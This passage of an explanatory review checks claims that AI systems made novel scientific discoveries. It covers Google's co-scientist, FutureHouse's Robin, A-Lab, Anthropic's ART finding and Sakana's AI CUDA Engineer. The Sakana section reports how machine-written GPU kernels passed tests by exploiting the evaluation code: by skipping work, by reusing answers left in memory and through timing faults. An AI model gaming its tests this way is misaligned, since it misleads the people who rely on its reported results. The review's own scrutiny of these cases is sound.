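But that material contained much of the answer, including a paper the team published in 2023 about how this family of genetic elements takes phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. The system may have reached the right answer partly because it did not take into account this apparent limit, which had held the researchers back. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

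Maria Liakata, the language-processing researcher who was unimpressed by Sakana's *Nature* paper, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information in this way. She called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

The comparison between two days and ten years is also misleading. The researchers spent much of the ten years on experiments to find out which explanation was true, whereas the system only proposed explanations. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, credits the system with solving a problem that people had solved first. The result also covers only one question, and a correct answer on a list of five hypotheses would come first by chance one time in five.

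In remarks quoted in *sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, Penadés said that the other four hypotheses all made sense and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If that hypothesis proves correct, it will be better evidence of originality than the one that matched, because nobody on the team already knew the answer.

*Cell* published the Imperial team's study later in 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the topic as one that the researchers "had independently discovered, but not yet published". Penadés and Costa co-authored that paper, so they count as invited experts rather than independent evaluators. The claim held in a narrower form. Specialists gave the system a well-chosen question and the relevant reading, and it combined published findings into a correct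 hypothesis that was not yet in print.

### Drug candidates for liver scarring and leukaemia

Google's other two demonstrations were about drugs. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes one, in which the team asked the system how epigenomic changes might contribute to liver scarring. These changes alter how a cell packages and marks its DNA, and so which genes are active. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor on the team, chose two other targets from the literature.

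The researchers tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells. Drugs that block HDACs or BRD4 reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not reduce scarring, and the drugs for Peltz's two targets did not work either.

The system therefore got two of its three targets right, and Peltz got neither of his two right. Someone picking three of the five targets at random would include both of the working ones 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about who chooses better. The organoids may also be misleading, because drugs against one of Peltz's targets had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. Either the mice or the organoids are a poor guide to that target in people.

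In the study, vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, reduced changes in DNA packaging by 91%. This does not mean that it reduced scar tissue by 91%.

Gottweis and colleagues call the system's suggestions "novel epigenetic targets", but two of them were already well known. In a 2015 *PNAS* paper entitled "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis", Ding and colleagues reduced scarring in mice with JQ1, one of the drugs that the Stanford team used ten years later. In 1999, Niki and colleagues reported in *Hepatology* that an HDAC inhibitor kept rat liver cells from turning into the cells that form scars. The organoid results may still be useful, since vorinostat is already an approved drug.

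A figure caption in the *Nature* paper also overstates the results, claiming that "all hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified" in independent laboratory experiments. The DNMT1 hypothesis failed its test, and the Imperial team had done its experiments before Google's system received the question.

For acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, Google's co-scientist proposed many existing drugs as possible treatments, and experts chose which ones to test. Gottweis and colleagues report that several drugs and combinations selectively killed leukaemia cells at doses realistic for patients. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, notes that the experiments used cell lines and that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. No outsider appears to have published a search for earlier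 work on the candidates, so their novelty is untested.

Google also asked biomedical experts to rate the system's proposals on 11 research problems. The proposals averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, and scored higher on both than the proposals of three ordinary language models. When the experts ranked the four systems from best (1) to worst (4), Google's had an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The novelty scores depended on what each expert already knew, and Gupta and Pruthi found heavy borrowing in machine-written proposals when they asked experts to search for it.

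### Robin and the glaucoma drug

FutureHouse announced Robin in May 2025 in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), which presented ripasudil as a "novel dAMD treatment" and as Robin's first discovery. Dry age-related macular degeneration (dAMD) is a major cause of blindness and has few treatments. Ripasudil is a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. It blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

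*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that a drug might act on. A language model compared the mechanisms in pairs and favoured one involving the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells swallow and digest debris, a process called phagocytosis, but do so poorly in macular degeneration. Robin then drew on about 400 more papers to suggest 30 existing drugs that might help.

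People tested the top five. One of them, a laboratory compound called Y-27632 that also blocks ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin proposed measuring which genes the compound affects, and its analysis agent found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Robin also proposed more drugs. People tested ten, and ripasudil performed best.

#### What researchers already knew about ROCK inhibitors

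Most of the elements of Robin's finding had already been published. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. They also cite a 2021 paper by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann. According to its title, blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in retinal cells lacking a particular receptor. When the FutureHouse team checked why Robin had chosen the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632, they found that its literature search had retrieved a paper in which the compound improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors.

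Looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis was not new either. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020) had reported a screen for such drugs in human retinal cells.

The remaining claim is that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, or proposed ROCK inhibitors for it because of their effect on phagocytosis. Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* mentions online discussion of earlier work on ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration and lists a 2017 review of their use in retinal disease, but names no earlier paper that proposed ripasudil for the dry form. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, told Tran that "anyone in the field would have known about this being a meaningful hypothesis".

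FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, no other group had made the proposal, and that people would have found it very hard to reach without the agents. Andrew White, the company's co-founder, welcomed comments that the idea was "obvious in retrospect", because they meant that people found it believable. The team conceded that the proposal was not a "move 37", the famously unexpected move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

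#### What people did, and what the cells showed

According to the announcement, the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven" and people only carried out the experiments. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise reports that people only named diseases and ran the experiments the system proposed.

Ghareeb and colleagues describe a larger role for people. The researchers turned Robin's outlines into working protocols. Robin had recommended feeding the cells pieces of light-sensing cells, which they swallow in the eye, but the team used fluorescent *E. coli* beads because those were available. Experts wrote the instructions the analysis agent depended on. They also compared sample hypotheses, and the team used their choices to write the prompt for the language model that ranked Robin's ideas. Robin still chose the mechanism and suggested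 the drugs, which is the most important part of the claim.

The laboratory evidence was weaker than the word "treatment" implies. The team tested ripasudil on a standard line of retinal cells in a dish. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The person also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues write that this background was minimal, so subtracting it does not explain the gap.

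The experiment also did not show that ripasudil is the better of the two ROCK inhibitors, because the team used it at five times the concentration of Y-27632 (100 micromolar versus 20). Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

In May 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint as *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The new abstract refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" where the preprint had "a novel treatment". The paper still states that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Finnemann, whose earlier work on ROCK the preprint had cited, is now a co-author.

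FutureHouse added an update to its original announcement when the *Nature* paper came out. The update reports tests in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue and are usually more realistic than a standard cell line. It does not mention ripasudil and instead highlights KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily clock. FutureHouse says that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this way of increasing phagocytosis. That claim may prove stronger than the one about ripasudil, but outsiders have not yet tested it.

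The claim that the ripasudil finding was new held up only in a narrower form. Robin connected a known effect of a known class of drugs to a disease in which the affected process was known to fail. The evidence that nobody had made this connection before is still mainly FutureHouse's own search. Nobody has tested whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease, and the candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to the *Nature* press release.

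### A-Lab's 41 materials

A-Lab is older than the other two systems and does not write papers, but its announcement led to the most thorough outside check of novelty. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that robots had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions of stable crystals. The robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products with X-rays. Software then determined whether each attempt had worked and changed the recipe if it hadn't.

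X-rays scattered by a crystal produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. Different structures can produce almost the same pattern, so a good fit does not prove that the structure is right.

A group led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London examined A-Lab's results compound by compound. They posted a first version of their analysis in 2024, about six weeks after A-Lab's paper appeared. In the published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They discuss 43 compounds because A-Lab's paper counted two more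 that needed human help.

Their main objection concerns disorder. The atomic sites in a crystal with equal numbers of iron and chromium atoms are like the squares of a chessboard. In an ordered crystal, iron sits on every white square and chromium on every black one, while in a disordered crystal, each square holds either element at random. Both have the same chemical formula, but chemists count them as different compounds.

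A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database that contains only ordered structures, in which each element has fixed positions. The database marks a structure as "theoretical" if it does not appear in the main catalogue of known crystals. It can therefore list the ordered version of a compound as theoretical even if chemists have for decades known a disordered version, in which elements share positions at random. If a robot makes the disordered version again and the software compares it only with the ordered structure, the software may find an acceptable fit and report a new material. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably known disordered compounds.

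Leeman and colleagues also found that some fits were too poor to support any conclusion, and that some patterns matched known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than the intended target. A few products were correctly identified but already known, including three that other chemists had reported after the prediction software's data were collected. Leeman and colleagues argue that the software checked only for evidence of its target, not for evidence of other products. They were nevertheless impressed that a laboratory could plan, make and measure compounds without human intervention.

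Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, that they meant A-Lab's materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of those and marked four as inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

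The claim of 41 new materials has therefore been withdrawn. The two groups still disagree about how many samples contained the intended compound, since Leeman and colleagues thought the software had misidentified the large majority. The figure of 36 carries some weight because reviewers for *Nature* assessed the authors' reanalysis. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, accepts the corrected record as evidence that a laboratory can run such a campaign automatically.

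The problem with disorder has continued since A-Lab. Juelsholt (2025) discussed an example in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a talk at the University of Liverpool. Microsoft's MatterGen software proposed an ordered crystal, TaCr₂O₆, but the laboratory produced a disordered one with the same proportions of tantalum, chromium and oxygen.

### Three meanings of "new"

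A "new" finding can be new to the system, unpublished, or unknown to specialists. The three announcements drew criticism partly because readers understood "new" in one of these senses when the evidence supported another.

| Finding | New to the system | Unpublished at the time | Unknown to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs use tails from many phages | The full answer, but not the theft of tails | Yes | No, the Imperial team knew |
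| BRD4 and HDACs as targets for liver scarring | Probably not | No | No |
| Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration | Apparently the pairing, but not the effect of ROCK inhibitors | Apparently the pairing | Disputed |
| A-Lab's compounds | Yes, apart from the one removed | No, according to Leeman and colleagues | No, according to Leeman and colleagues |

A result that is new only to the system can still show that the system works. The gene-transfer test was useful because the Imperial team had the answer and the system did not. Kosmos's repetition of an unpublished mouse study was the same kind of test. Such a test requires a record of the text the system had already processed, and it adds nothing to human knowledge.

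Finding out whether a result is unpublished requires a literature search. Anthropic's claim to have found a new enzyme system can be checked this way, and so could Google's liver targets. The search has to cover every name for the idea. A-Lab's software missed known compounds because the database did not list their disordered forms.

It is harder to establish whether specialists would have thought of something themselves. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Researchers had described how it works by 2010, but they only discovered that it also protects hearing ten years later, when they screened large numbers of drugs. In hindsight, the effect followed from what they already knew about the drug. A system that inferred this in 2011 from published facts alone would still have given specialists valuable information.

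Kording's objection and FutureHouse's reply are both hard to test after the event, because many good ideas look obvious once somebody has stated them. It would be fairer to ask specialists for their own proposals before showing them the machine's. Google came close to this when it collected experts' best guesses for 15 biomedical problems. But it used the co-scientist's own automated rating to compare the quality of those guesses with that of the machine's answers, and it did not report how often the experts had already thought of what the machine proposed.

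## Did Claude discover a new enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. A-Lab's developers faced a similar dispute, and explained more than two years after their announcement that by "new" they had meant new to their own platform.

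The finding was the first result from a biology laboratory that Anthropic opened in the spring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company had confirmed the laboratory's existence only five days before the announcement.

### The three parts of ART

A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, whereas cells usually copy DNA into RNA. CRISPR is an immune system that bacteria use against phages, the viruses that infect them. Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* explains that a piece of RNA recognises foreign genetic code and triggers a Cas enzyme, which often cuts up the invader. The bacterium stores the sequences for these RNA guides in an array, where a short stretch of DNA repeats at regular intervals with a different guide sequence in each gap. Biologists turned CRISPR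 into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides.

Anthropic named its finding array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it and an array of repeats. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, places the system in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. An ART array has between 3 and 21 copies of its repeat, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Each copy is about 200 DNA letters long. None of the arrays has the genes for Cas enzymes nearby. ART therefore resembles CRISPR in its layout, but nobody has shown that the two work alike.

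Parts of this were already known. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Yoon and colleagues note that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and with RNA encoded nearby. Anthropic claims that Claude appears to have been the first to notice this partner gene and this array.

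### How the agents found the repeats

Biologists usually search large DNA databases with software that looks for features they specified in advance. An expert then reads the results for oddities that the software was not set up to find. Yoon and colleagues argue that experts cannot keep up, because these databases double in size every four years. They wanted to know whether a language model could do the expert's reading.

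They gave Claude Mythos 5 one research brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. Constantin gives these figures from the technical report:

- 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, without human input
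- 215.6 million tokens of text, or about 227,000 per session
- about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases collected
- 3,564 families of possible partner genes scored
- 19 reports filed for people to read

ART came from a side investigation, although these figures look like a single list that the agents kept shortening. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye" and called the DNA "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.

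Computers can easily spot repeats in DNA, and a standard program, Tandem Repeats Finder, has done so since 1999. But someone has to run it on the right piece of DNA and decide that the result is worth pursuing. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the agent did the equivalent of both, although it was asked to find new enzyme systems in general. This is the most impressive part of the story, because a conventional search would have missed the repeats unless it had been set up to look for them.

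Yoon and colleagues base their account on transcripts of the agents' sessions. They also report signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These signals help explain how Claude could recognise the pattern without a special program, but they cannot show whether it had another reason to look there.

### What the laboratory work showed

Anthropic's scientists tested whether cells copy the array into RNA and found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In previously published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. That is a large share for DNA that codes for no protein, so the array is less likely to be a useless leftover. The data are public, so outsiders can check this figure without a laboratory.

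Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, roughly as guide RNAs direct a Cas enzyme. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. Nobody knows what the partner gene does. The main reason to call the three parts a system is that they sit next to one another. This is a reasonable clue in phages and bacteria, where genes that work together are often adjacent. A stronger case would require experiments showing that removing one part changes what the others do.

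Anthropic was similarly cautious, according to 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The company said that ART's future as a tool depends on finding out what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage controls the system. A press summary reproduced in SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) was less careful, describing enzymes "that work in a new way" although nobody has shown that they work.

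Anthropic's own staff did all the laboratory work, and the technical report lists six authors, all affiliated with Anthropic. A month earlier, the company had used outside laboratories to make and test the proteins in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). No outside group appears to have repeated the ART experiments.

### The claim from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes the same patterns in the same viruses. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as quoted by Recul. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates that work back to 2022. Mestre could plausibly have noticed the arrays first, because in 2020 he was the lead author of a survey in *Nucleic Acids Research* that classified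 retrons, a group of bacterial reverse transcriptase systems that also have three parts.

Dated drafts and analysis files could show whether he knew of the repeats before September 2026. Until he publishes them, outsiders cannot compare his results with Anthropic's. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and by that rule Anthropic has priority. But most people who read that Claude had discovered a "novel" system will have assumed that no biologist already knew about it.

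Mestre's objection also helps Anthropic, because if two groups found the same arrays separately, the pattern is less likely to be an error in the agents' analysis.

The more troubling concern is that the two findings may not have been separate. Mestre had used Claude extensively during his doctorate, and he kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. If Anthropic had trained Claude on that material, the agent might have recognised the arrays as interesting because a human expert had already written that they were.

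Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and acknowledges that he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul reports that Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. Anyone who studies these enzymes closely and looks at the DNA next to them could find the repeats, and Anthropic had set hundreds of agents to study the enzymes. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

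Edison Scientific faced a similar doubt about one Kosmos result and reran the system with models trained before the human team's paper appeared. Anthropic could repeat its search with a model trained before Mestre first uploaded his drafts. If the older model found ART, that would largely rule out a leak, but a failure would be hard to interpret because an older model may be worse at reading DNA. Unless the older model finds ART, the answer depends on training records that only Anthropic can inspect, so any scientist who drafts unpublished work with a commercial model has to rely on the developer's word.

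The claim of novelty has held in a narrower form. The enzyme was known, but the array and the partner gene had apparently not been published, and even the main challenge to Anthropic's priority relies on unpublished work. ART therefore seems to be new in the second of the three senses raised by the disputes over Google's co-scientist, Robin and A-Lab, that of being unpublished. It is disputed whether specialists already knew of it, and whether it was new to Claude depends on whether the model's training data or inputs described it.

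### How much people directed

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Claude "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system, but it also described its new way of doing biology as one in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". According to Recul, Anthropic says that people contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work.

The technical report separates the work into two phases. In the first, the agents searched the database for 21.5 hours without human intervention, and one of them noticed the repeats. In the second, Anthropic's scientists directed the follow-up on what the agents had reported, which produced the evidence that the array is active. "Autonomously" fairly describes the first phase but not the second.

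Before the first phase began, people had also chosen the database and decided to search for reverse transcriptases, a family with a strong record of producing useful tools. They had built the software that assigned and reviewed the agents' tasks. Anthropic says a single team does everything "from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab", so the scientists' expertise may have shaped the model as well as the brief. The agent was therefore searching where experts already expected to find something, though this doesn't mean anyone told it to look for repeats.

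Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI agents do well at "grunt work" when experts in the field direct them, and he noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed. He thinks there has been a real change, because an agent took a broad instruction and decided for itself what mattered in the data.

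Finkelstein is right about the setting, but "grunt work" understates what Anthropic describes. The term fits collecting 200,000 enzyme clusters and scoring their neighbours. Anthropic says Claude stopped at an odd stretch of DNA and then checked whether anyone had described it, which Yoon and colleagues say human experts do at the end of a search.

It is harder to tell how often the agents' judgement was good, because Anthropic's announcement is about ART, which was one of 19 reports. If most of the others were also sound leads, the agents are good at recognising what matters, but if most were already known or mistaken, people did much of the recognising when they chose which report to pursue. The same question arose over Zochi, whose developers announced one paper without saying how many they had chosen it from. Anthropic, by contrast, has given the total.

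The claim of autonomy is untested because no outsider has published a check of the agents' sessions. An expert's opinion of the announcement cannot replace such a check, which would need the exact brief, the complete transcripts and all 19 reports. Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim, that an agent noticed the array during an unattended search that experts had set up. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, gave many readers a broader one, that the AI "made this discovery mostly on its own".

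Anthropic posted the technical report on 11 October on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers that have not been peer reviewed. It modified the announcement on 28 October, after the international press had begun covering the dispute, but did not change the headline or the opening claim of "only high-level direction." The page's short description is more modest: "Claude agents found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown."

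### Is noticing a pattern a discovery?

Several biologists objected more to the word "discovery" than to how credit was assigned. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and told CNN that they "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture". Sudre was enthusiastic about the agent's judgement but said that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

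Anthropic's best reply is the history of CRISPR, which it recounts in the announcement. CRISPR also began as an unexplained repeat, and its discovery is now widely accepted as important. Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka found the repeat in 1987 while sequencing a gene in *E. coli*. Experiments first showed in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from phages, and biologists turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012.

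But the same history also supports the critics. Ishino's group discovered a repeat, and other people took the next twenty-five years to discover an immune system and invent an editing tool. If the 1987 paper had announced a new immune system, it would have been a lucky guess. The history is also a biased sample, since people remember the rare repeat that led to a Nobel Prize and forget those that led nowhere.

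Anthropic's second reason for optimism, as Constantin reports it, is that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is less informative than it sounds, because a working reverse transcriptase makes DNA copies by definition, so almost any system built around one can do at least one of the three.

Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who helped develop CRISPR for gene editing, takes a favourable view that does not depend on ART becoming a tool. After looking at the material, he called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to 张, and he thought the arrays deserved further study. Yoon and colleagues similarly conclude in their abstract that language models can "initiate biological discoveries". Both descriptions fit the evidence better than the headline does, because finding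 an odd pattern worth a biologist's time is a contribution even when the pattern's purpose is unknown.

Searches like this could also be valuable if they became routine. Anthropic hopes they will do in hours what takes experts weeks or months of analysis. One successful search doesn't show how often that will happen, and even when it does, the delay moves to the laboratory, where people still have to work out what each pattern is for.

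Amodei suggested that ART could turn out to be a new way to edit genes, but this is untested. Evidence that the enzyme works and that the short RNAs determine where it acts would be the first real support for the idea. If the enzyme proved inactive or unrelated to the RNAs, ART would still be an unusual arrangement of phage DNA, but there would be little basis for comparing it with CRISPR.

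## Which results were withdrawn or corrected after outsiders checked them?

After biologists disputed Anthropic's ART announcement, the company edited the page but kept the headline. In 2025, Sakana AI withdrew a claim that its software could make common AI operations run 10 to 100 times faster, and an OpenAI executive deleted a post announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Outsiders found the fault in each claim within days. Intology also announced speed-ups of up to 100 times for its Locus system that year. No outsider appears to have published a test of that claim, and Intology does not appear to have changed it.

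### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most AI researchers never write kernels, because PyTorch, a widely used programming library, supplies ready-made ones. A specialist can sometimes write faster ones, for example by merging two operations so that the chip does not have to store an intermediate result and read it back. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, but few people have the skill to write them, so software that wrote good kernels automatically would be valuable.

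On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented software that uses language models to write kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics chip, and are meant to run fast. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips.) The models first translate a PyTorch operation into a kernel, then write about 40 variations. A test program compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed. The fastest correct kernels go back to the models as examples for the next round. Sakana ran the software on all 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark.

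The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the launch claim that the system had found kernels "with speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's. Sakana's project page listed even higher speed-ups of 381 and 147 times for two operations. But the paper gave a median speed-up of 1.34 times across all 250 tasks, so the launch claim described only the extremes. Some journalists also wrongly reported that the software sped up the training of AI models. The paper covered only the calculations needed to run an already trained model.

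Sakana had published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable chip could time one against PyTorch's version of the same operation. Users of the social network X started doing so almost immediately. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a bug and wrote that Sakana's original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way". Sakana credited the user main_horse with discovering that its system had found a way to "cheat". The web page *AI CUDA Engineer*, a set of notes, dates Sakana's admission to 22 February, two days after the paper.

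### How a test can turn a slowdown into a speed-up

Suppose PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds to multiply two matrices and a new kernel takes 9, three times as long. The computer's main processor hands the job to the GPU, which works separately. A correct timer runs from the handover until the GPU finishes. If the timer does not wait for the new kernel to finish, it stops right after the handover, at perhaps 0.03 milliseconds. The test program then divides 3 by 0.03 and reports a speed-up of 100 times.

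The fault has to affect the new kernel but not PyTorch's, or the two errors would roughly cancel out. This can happen when the new kernel runs in a different queue from the one the timer measures. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists this among the common ways machine-written kernels get false scores.

Sakana admitted that a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" had let kernels avoid the check for correct answers in some cases. The Stanford lab describes a general fault of this kind. The test program computes the right answer with PyTorch and leaves it in memory. If the program then gives a new kernel the same memory for its output, the kernel can do nothing and still pass, because the right answer is already there. A kernel that does nothing might also take 0.03 milliseconds, so even an accurate timer would record a speed-up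 of 100 times.

Sakana wrote in a note added to its paper that the exploit affected only "a small percentage of cases". That may be true, but the software tried about 40 kernels for each task and kept the fastest one that passed, so a single kernel that skipped the work could set the record for its task. A rare fault can therefore account for many of the most extreme results, which were the ones in the launch claim.

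Some of the benchmark's tasks were also flawed. Sakana reported a 112-fold speed-up on a task that ends by normalising groups of numbers and averaging them. Normalising shifts each group so that its average is zero, so unless other settings shift the numbers again, the final answer is zero for any input. A program that just outputs zero would be correct and extremely fast. This may explain the reported speed-up, but such a program would be useless for running a real model.

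METR published a warning about such tasks on 14 February, six days before the launch. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described how METR's researchers had removed or changed weak KernelBench tasks and replaced the default timing method. Sakana cited this work but kept the tasks unchanged to make its results easy to compare with earlier ones. It wrote that it had checked its best kernels for accuracy and for trivial code. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company had discarded some early results because the software had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. Sakana therefore knew about this type of fault before the launch, but its checks did not catch every case.

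A simple calculation can expose some false speed results without a rerun. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in the Stanford lab's example, so a test that records less than 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

### What Sakana changed

In its statement, Sakana apologised for its "oversight", said it had made the test program more robust, and promised to revise the paper and its results. Its chief executive, David Ha, soon gave the newspaper Nikkei Asia a lower estimate. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes him as expecting the gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". The kernels would then be 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch's, rather than the 10 to 100 times Sakana had announced.

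The full revision took about seven months and became a different paper. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented an updated version of the software and a new benchmark that tests each kernel under several conditions. On 200 of the old KernelBench tasks, the updated software achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times with all the tasks included and 1.49 times without the flawed ones. Loopholes in the old benchmark had produced false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

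On the new benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. Some lost their advantage when the researchers changed the input size. Newer language models produced these kernels, so the results do not measure how fast the original kernels were.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports an outside team's later review of the original kernels. For each of 59 KernelBench tasks, a language model read the kernels that Sakana's archive marked as correct, starting with the fastest, until it found an acceptable one. It read 450 kernels in total and found an acceptable one for 52 tasks. It rejected every candidate for five tasks, and the archive had no correct kernel for the other two. The accepted kernels had an average speed-up of 1.13 on Sakana's own timings.

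This is the best outside estimate of what the first system achieved, but the team did not rerun the kernels, and it was comparing them with its own system's. For comparison with the original claim, the team calculated that the hardware would limit even perfect kernels using faster, less precise arithmetic to an average speed-up of about 7.5 times over its version of PyTorch across the same 59 tasks. Individual tasks can allow much more, particularly where PyTorch's method is wasteful. For example, multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. A program that treats this as an ordinary multiplication does thousands of times more arithmetic on large matrices, so Sakana's reported speed-up of 57 times on that task could be genuine.

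Sakana withdrew the claim of 10- to 100-fold speed-ups. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that language models can write kernels somewhat faster than PyTorch's for many operations. The median speed-up of 1.34-fold in Sakana's first paper was already close to this.

### Intology's Locus

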